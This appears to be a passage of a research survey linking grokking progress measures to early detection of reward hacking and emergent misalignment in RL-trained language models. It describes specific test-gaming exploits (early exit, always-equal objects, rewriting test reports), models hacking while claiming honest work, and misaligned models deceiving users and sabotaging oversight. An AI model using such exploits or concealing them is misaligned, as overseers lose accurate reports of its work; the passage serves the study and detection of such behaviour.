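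### Quiet neurons and robust weights

Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, tried three measures outside arithmetic. The main network had three layers and trained on 1,000 MNIST images, starting from weights eight times their usual size. Activation sparsity is the share of neuron outputs below a small threshold. Absolute weight entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}| \log |w_{ij}|$$

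over the weights of a layer. Approximate local circuit complexity measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change when one sets a random 10% of a layer's weights to zero.

Activation sparsity levelled off just before test accuracy rose. Weight entropy stayed flat while the network overfitted and fell sharply as it generalized, so it gave no early warning. The predictions also became less sensitive to missing weights.

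Golechha argued mainly against the theory that grokking happens because the weights shrink. When he added a small reward for large weights to the training objective, the weights grew throughout training, the network still grokked, and the new measures behaved much as before. This is evidence that grokking doesn't require shrinking weights, but it doesn't show that the new measures cause grokking.

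Weight entropy is also hard to interpret, because the absolute weights don't add up to 1 as probabilities would. Shrinking any weight below about 0.37 lowers $H$, whether or not the network is learning anything. In the run with growing weights, $H$ may have fallen because most weights shrank while a few became large.

A plateau in sparsity is also a poor early sign of grokking. One can recognize it only after the curve has been flat for a while, and Golechha shows no network that levelled off and then failed to generalize. The comparison run with dropout generalized without a delay, so it can't show whether sparsity also levels off in networks that never generalize. This MNIST set-up is also close to the one in which the features got worse during the plateau, so a signal there need not come from a growing hidden solution.

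*Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) proposes a related signal, the share of inactive neurons. This share fell during memorization and then rose, and with stronger weight decay both the turning point and the jump in test accuracy came sooner. In *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025), a network without weight decay and with ordinary starting weights showed no change in sparsity and no grokking. These results are consistent with sparsity being a useful signal, but also with weight decay causing both the sparsity and the jump. Sparsity can also rise before test loss gets worse, as it did in work by Huesmann and colleagues cited in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026).

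Some measures might give earlier signals but are harder to assess. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (*Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, 2024) measure synergy, the information that neurons carry only in combination, and report that early peaks in synergy can predict whether grokking occurs. Humayun and colleagues (2024) measure local complexity. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each, and local complexity is the density of these regions near a given input. In their examples of grokking, it falls, rises and falls again. *Two Speeds of Learning* points out that measuring local complexity requires tuning for each architecture, which is a problem without knowing what a correct warning would look like.

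### Lead times and false alarms

| Measure | When it moves | Runs without a jump | Best use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted and excluded loss | Thousands of epochs before the jump | Excluded loss did not rise in a run without weight decay | Explaining the jump |
| Early oscillations (Notsawo and colleagues) | Thousands of steps before | Many, but no error rate | Guessing whether a network will generalize |
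| Gradient avalanches (Wang) | 100 to 200 epochs before | Yes, but no error rate | Noticing differences between groups of networks |
| Loops in the embedding (Tang and colleagues) | At the jump or about 1,000 steps after | Yes, with shuffled labels | Describing the new solution |
| Activation sparsity (Golechha) | Just before | None that failed to generalize | Possibly noticing a change |
| Weight entropy (Golechha) | At the jump | None that failed to generalize | Describing the change |

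The missing error rates matter because even a fairly accurate measure can produce many false alarms. In Lin and Wang's even-or-odd task, 105 of 1,000 runs had a long plateau followed by a sharp rise. A measure that flagged 90% of those runs and 10% of the rest would give about 95 correct warnings and 90 false ones. Checking a run repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If each checkpoint had an independent 1% chance of one, 55% of runs without this pattern would have at least one false alarm over 80 checkpoints.

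### What happens in language models

The best-known sudden change in language-model training is the formation of induction heads, two-part circuits that continue repeated sequences. Barez and colleagues describe how Olsson and colleagues (2022) tracked this change by scoring how much a model benefits from earlier text. The score is the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the loss on the 50th. In Olsson's models, induction heads formed after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and the score changed abruptly in the same period, while the overall training loss showed only a small bump.

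The score revealed a change that was barely visible in the overall loss, but the circuit gave little advance warning of the ability because the two appeared together. Olsson and colleagues found stronger, causal evidence by altering the attention layer to supply information about the previous token from the start, so the circuit needed only one layer. One-layer models then acquired an ability that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier.

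Other circuits appear before the behavior they support. In a study by Chen and colleagues, attention patterns that follow grammatical structure emerged before a language model improved on a grammar test, and suppressing the patterns delayed the improvement. Zucchet and colleagues found that circuits for recalling facts formed while the models' factual knowledge had plateaued. These are the closest parallels to the example run, but both teams knew which structure to look for.

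General measures have mostly been useful after the fact. The local learning coefficient, which Lakkapragada used to study waiting times, changes at points in transformer training that match known developments, but Barez and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown that it can predict one. POLCA, a 2026 method by Kangaslahti and colleagues, groups training examples whose losses change together. It finds concepts that a model learns abruptly even when the overall loss shows no sudden change. The method helps identify what changed, but it needs loss curves that already include the change.

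*Grokking in LLM Pretraining* (2025) comes closest to looking for grokking itself in a large model. It studies a 7-billion-parameter language model whose layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. As memorization turned into generalization, the paths that examples took through the experts became more similar and more consistent. Researchers can measure these paths during training without a separate test set.

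This method monitors generalization as it happens rather than forecasting when it will begin. The evidence comes from one model, so it can't show how often the paths would change in a training run that never led to generalization. Most models without experts have no such paths to measure, and the paper leaves finding an equivalent for them to future work. Barez and colleagues caution more generally that pretraining differs from grokking experiments in the amount of data, the weight decay and the number of passes over each example, and that nobody has shown that the quantitative results carry over.

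Actual forecasts for language models rely more on smaller or partly trained models than on general internal measures. Biderman and colleagues (2023) tried to predict which training passages a large model would memorize, using smaller models and early checkpoints of the large one. Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on a chosen task, which makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They could predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute, based on how this shift depended on the amount of fine-tuning data. Both methods require researchers to name the behavior first, so they can't be used to predict one that nobody has thought to test for.

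## What this implies for exploits that appear suddenly

An exploit is behavior that earns high reward or low loss without doing what the designers intended. Many exploits come from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries actions and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. When a model learns to exploit a flaw in its reward, researchers call it reward hacking.

In modular addition, the Fourier circuit grew for thousands of epochs before test accuracy moved. If exploits develop the same way, a model that suddenly starts hacking has been developing the exploit for some time, and researchers might detect it before it becomes common. Early detection requires that the exploit depend on a mechanism inside the model, that the mechanism grow well before the exploit is visible, and that researchers recognize the mechanism while it is growing. Grokking supports the second condition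 on a few small tasks. It is weak evidence for the third, because researchers measured the circuit only after analyzing the finished network.

### Abrupt exploits in larger networks

The comparison comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022). They trained networks in four simulated settings on nine proxy rewards, each standing in for a true reward that they used only for evaluation. As the networks got larger, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. Four of these drops were abrupt and came with a change of strategy.

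In one traffic simulation, a neural network controlled cars joining a highway. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, so the cars on the highway, which far outnumbered them, never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but the average commute got longer because the cars on the ramp were stuck.

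An epidemic simulation is a less clear case. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because the true reward includes the political damage from acting before the public sees signs of infection.

Pan and colleagues wrote that such transitions come with little warning, and called for interpretability methods that identify new behavior before it dominates. Nanda and colleagues cite this work as a reason to look for hidden progress and write that as little as 30% more parameters can lead to reward hacking.

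Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the network, while grokking happens over training time. Networks just below and just above the critical size are trained separately, so an abrupt difference between them doesn't show whether either changed abruptly during training. Pan and colleagues varied training time only in an Atari game, as a robustness check. In that game, the true reward first rose with the proxy and later fell, and none of the four abrupt transitions came from it.

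They also used detectors that compared a network's actions with those of a smaller, trusted one, and didn't look for signals inside the network being tested. Each of the three detectors had at least one task on which it rated a bad network as more suspicious than a good one less than 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

### A rare action that earns more

A two-action example shows how an exploit could take over suddenly during training even though training always favors it. Suppose a model can act honestly or use an exploit that always earns one unit more reward. A single logit $\theta$ sets the exploit's probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. If training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, without sampling noise, then

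$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2$$

The factor $p$ appears twice in the second equation for different reasons. A rare exploit gets little reinforcement because the model seldom tries it, and a given increase in its logit also adds little to a small probability. The time from $p_0$ to $p_1$ is

$$t = \left[\frac{1}{1-p} - \frac{1}{p} + 2\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right]_{p_0}^{p_1}$$

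Starting from a probability of 0.1%, this gives:

| Time | Probability of the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 501 | 0.2% |
| 905 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 1,013 | 50% |
| 1,026 | 90% |

The exploit takes about 1,013 units of time to reach 50% probability and stays below 10% for about 99% of that time. This is the same kind of accelerating growth as in sparse parity. Unlike in grokking, the progress is hidden only because the exploit is rare. The quantity that grows is the probability of the behavior itself, so enough samples would reveal everything that looking inside this model would.

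The numbers depend on how training uses the reward. Many RL methods, including the widely used GRPO, compare each answer with a group of other answers to the same problem and divide by the spread of their rewards. This reinforces rare successes more strongly. For large groups, the growth rate becomes $(p(1-p))^{3/2}$, and the probability is below 10% for about 92% of the time it takes to reach 50%, so the change would still look sudden.

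An exploit also has an advantage only where honest attempts fail. If the reward is 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing, and honest attempts at a problem pass 90% of the time, an exploit that always passes earns only 0.1 more on average. The exploit then takes ten times as long to become common during training as it would if honest attempts always failed.

The calculation does not apply to an exploit that the model never tries, because training cannot reinforce it directly. If an exploit has a probability of one in a million and a run samples 100,000 answers, there is about a 90% chance that it never appears. Its first appearance would be a matter of luck, as in Millidge's account of grokking, and there might be no earlier growth to detect. Discovery can therefore be truly sudden, even if the exploit then spreads predictably. The probability could still rise beforehand if training reinforces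 related behavior that relies on the same weights.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports results consistent with this. Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models on programming problems with tests that three known exploits could fool. Before RL, they fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the exploits. Both Olmo models then learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did in either of its two runs. When the prompt also described the exploits, all four models learned to hack.

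Knowing about an exploit was apparently not enough for the GPT-OSS models, perhaps because they rarely or never tried it. They may also have solved more problems honestly, which would have reduced the exploit's advantage. The researchers found that harder problems made hacking more consistent. In the runs without hints in the prompt, they had to encourage exploration, partly by sampling more answers per problem.

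### Predicting the takeover from behavior alone

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied a realistic version of the two-action example. They collected 325 RL runs on programming problems with two loopholes, and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the model's answers were hacks.

In the example, an exploit that starts out more common always takes over sooner, but in the real runs, some models that hacked more often at the start took much longer to reach the onset. Repeated runs with the same settings also reached it at different times. The timing also depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers the model sampled for each one.

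Deng and colleagues nevertheless predicted it fairly well with a simulator that ignores the model's weights. For each problem, the simulator stores the probabilities that the model answers correctly, hacks or does something else. It samples answers from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities with rules fitted to earlier runs, including rules for how results on one problem affect the others.

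They fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the median onset of hacking for eight training set-ups of a 4-billion-parameter model. The error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five actual runs of each set-up. Five runs are presumably too few when onset times vary so much. The simulator also helped them find an order of problems that let a model train 96.6% longer before hacking took over.

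An exploit's takeover can therefore be predictable without any signal from inside the model. But the method needs a detector that recognizes the exploit and earlier runs in which it has already spread, so it can't predict an exploit that nobody has seen.

### Inner signals before hacking becomes common

The most direct evidence of hidden progress before an exploit appears comes from Beigi, Jin and Huang's *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026). They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with RL, using an incomplete set of tests with the same three loopholes as in the experiments by Golechha and colleagues. A solution could return an object that compares as equal to any expected answer, end the program before the tests ran, or rewrite the test report. They used a complete set of tests, kept out of training, to measure whether the solutions worked.

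At each checkpoint, they gave the model the same problems with the same candidate solutions, some of which were hacks. They asked the model whether each solution solved the task, whether it would pass the training tests, and how it could pass them without solving the task. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5.

They also looked for signs of these three abilities in the model's internal activity just before it answered. For each ability, they took the average activity at step 200 on high-scoring examples and subtracted the average on low-scoring ones. They then measured how far earlier checkpoints had moved along the resulting direction.

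The three inner signals emerged at about steps 22, 43 and 96, and the corresponding answers passed a fixed threshold at about steps 27, 47 and 103. Sustained hacking (a hack rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations) began at about step 164, almost 70 steps after the last inner signal, which tracks reasoning about how to exploit the tests.

All of these quantities rise over training, so the order alone doesn't show that the signals predict hacking. Beigi and colleagues therefore compared checkpoints with similar current hack rates, using the share of known hacks for which the model's answers scored highly on all three questions. The table shows the average hack rate 20 steps later:

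| Share of hacks with high scores | Hack rate now under 5% | Intermediate hack rate | Hack rate now 15 to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Medium | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

Checkpoints that rarely hacked but had high scores later hacked more than checkpoints that already hacked often but had low scores. This forecast used the model's answers to direct questions, not its internal activity. The internal signals appeared slightly earlier, but the comparison doesn't show how well they would forecast hacking on their own.

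The signals came before hacking was common, but not before the first hack. In one example from Beigi and colleagues, the model had already found one of the exploits by step 40. At first it defended the hack as a correct solution. By step 140, it acknowledged that the hack didn't solve the problem but submitted it anyway because the tests would accept it. A monitor that could recognize this exploit might have detected it before step 96, when the signal for exploit reasoning emerged.

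The directions also depend on hindsight, since they come from step 200, when hacking was well established. Choosing the Fourier circuit's key frequencies from the finished network has the same limitation. Some of the early growth may be ordinary progress in understanding code, because a model that can judge whether a solution works and whether tests will accept it is also better at writing honest solutions.

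Beigi and colleagues tested whether the directions matter for hacking by removing all three from the model's activity. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed control directions, while accuracy on ordinary coding questions fell only from 61% to 59%. But the model also wrote fewer partly correct solutions that passed the training tests, and more of its solutions failed. The directions seem to support hacking as part of a broader tendency to write code aimed at passing the tests.

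A model's written reasoning is a less reliable signal. When Beigi and colleagues asked a model directly how exploits worked, 32.7% of what it recognized was missing from its written reasoning. Golechha and colleagues found that penalizing a model for drifting too far from the starting model could lead it to hack while writing that it was solving the problem honestly.

Other work looks for warnings within a single task. Without using any examples of hacking, *Breaking Bad* (2026) identifies an internal state that represents a task going badly. This state grows stronger as the model's attempts fail, before the model resorts to a hack. The researchers tested the state's causal role by strengthening or weakening it. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) follows internal activity while a model writes its answer. Such signals might help stop a hack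 in progress, but they don't show how the tendency to hack develops over training.

### Broad misbehavior after narrow training

A model can also start misbehaving in ways that training never rewarded. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a language model on insecure code could make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reported that models that learned to hack in the company's production RL environments also became misaligned on unrelated tests. Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce this with open models and found consistent hacking but much less consistent misalignment. Their training curves track these behaviors rather than signals inside the model.

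*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports an internal signal that appeared before the misaligned behavior. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, some of which people can interpret. Among 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, the one that most strongly controlled misalignment was active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in fine-tuned models.

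Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned separate copies of the model on 6,000 examples, varying the share of bad ones. With 5% bad examples, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, but the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were bad health advice, or when 75% were insecure code.

These copies differed in how much bad data they were trained on, not in how long they were trained. A copy trained on 5% bad examples was not an earlier stage of one trained on 75%, so the result shows that the feature is more sensitive than the test, but not that it would give a warning during a training run. The result does suggest that a model can score 0% on the test despite a real change. Another copy, trained to hack its reward, also scored 0% while the feature became more active. Three other tests showed that this copy had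 become more likely to deceive users, sabotage oversight and invent facts.

Evidence from within training runs is less encouraging. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), Turner and colleagues (2025) found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behavior along a single direction in a model's weights. To follow up, Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. In one version, the part of the model being trained could change only along a single direction.

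The test for a transition was to compare the direction in which the weights had just moved with the direction in which they moved next. The weights turned sharply around step 200 in the first round, but this didn't match the rise in misaligned answers, and the later rounds had no such turn. In these runs, a turn in the weights didn't reliably precede or accompany the change in behavior.

This is a fair challenge to using abrupt turns as a warning sign, but not to slow accumulation, because a mechanism that kept growing in one direction would never produce a sharp turn. The experiments also used one model and mainly one kind of advice. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if another model rated its alignment below 30 out of 100 and its coherence above 50, so their curves would not show changes in behavior that didn't cross these thresholds.

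They found another reason to be cautious about sudden changes in behavior. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to make the model behave well again, and it then resisted further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of this effect disappeared when the lengths were closer.

| Work | What varied | Inner signal compared with the behavior |
|---|---|---|
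| Pan and colleagues | Mainly network size | Not measured |
| Deng and colleagues | Training time | Not used for the forecast |
| Golechha and colleagues | Training time | Not in the training curves |
| Beigi and colleagues | Training time | Before hacking was common, but partly after the first hacks |
| *Breaking Bad* | Failed attempts at a task | Before the hack |
| Wang and colleagues | Share of bad training data | Before the misalignment test detected anything |
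| Rao and colleagues | Training time | No reliable relation |

Only two studies, Beigi et al. and Rao et al., compared internal signals with behavior over training, the comparison that matters for grokking. They used different signals and got different results. Beigi et al. used directions fitted to specific abilities, while Rao et al. used a general measure of how the weights moved. The difference in results fits the pattern in modular addition, where measures based on the finished circuit have given the clearest early signals.

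### How exploits differ from modular addition

Researchers knew which circuit to look for in modular addition, but they don't know what the mechanism behind a new exploit will look like, and most of what changes inside the model may be irrelevant. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examined the features that changed most when fine-tuning made four models misaligned. Most of these features had no apparent connection to alignment and instead tracked things like conversation structure, prompt structure or particular tokens.

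Wang and colleagues had an advantage here because they built their list of features from GPT-4o's original training data, before fine-tuning made the model misaligned. The toxic persona feature was among the 100 whose activity increased most, even without the misalignment test. But they needed the test to show which of those 100 caused misalignment. They also point out that their case was relatively easy, since the bad behavior was already known and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow.

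A large model also learns many things at once, and an exploit may require little new ability. Before RL began, the coding models could probably already write a program that exits early, so training might only have had to make this more likely. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning strengthens personas the model learned from its original training data. In such cases, most of the slow growth may have happened long before anyone started looking for the exploit, and the final change could be quick.

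In RL, the training data also change with the model, because the model produces its own examples. The example run used the same 3,830 pairs throughout. Each success with an exploit makes it more common in later examples, which speeds up its growth. Chance matters more too, because one early success can change what the model tries next. Designers may also close loopholes during training, which can make the mechanism researchers are tracking obsolete.

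Finally, weight decay favored the Fourier circuit in the example run, whereas an exploit usually replaces other solutions because it earns more reward. The reward may therefore reveal the change to someone who can compare it with a better measure of success. In the run by Beigi and colleagues, the share of solutions that passed the training tests rose to 86%, while the share that passed the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%.

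### Time to detect an exploit

Slow accumulation gives researchers more chances to notice an exploit, but only if they check often enough. The combined score that Beigi and colleagues used for their forecasts passed 35% about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. Someone who checked every 50 steps could have missed that interval.

The warning time got shorter once the model had learned to hack. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three loopholes, the model switched to the remaining one. Its answers showed that it recognized the new opportunity only 12 to 17 steps before hacks through that loophole increased.

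A clean behavioral test is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose the model in the two-action example gives 1,000 answers without using the exploit. If the exploit's probability were 0.01%, the model would do this about 90% of the time, and the exploit would need another 10,000 units of time to reach 50%. If the probability were 0.3%, the model would still produce a clean result about 5% of the time, but the exploit would reach 50% in only about 344 units. A larger test would distinguish these cases better, but only if it could detect the exploit and gave the model a chance to use it.

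An inner signal can't settle the question by itself either, because a model may be able to hack even when its reward doesn't favor hacking. At about step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched one copy of their model to a reward based on the complete tests. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. The combined score stayed at about 73%, so it would have wrongly predicted hacking under the new reward.

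It better predicted what would happen if the loopholes returned. Beigi and colleagues restored the original reward after 80 steps with the better one, and sustained hacking began again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time, although a behavioral test just before the switch would have found a hack rate of 3%.
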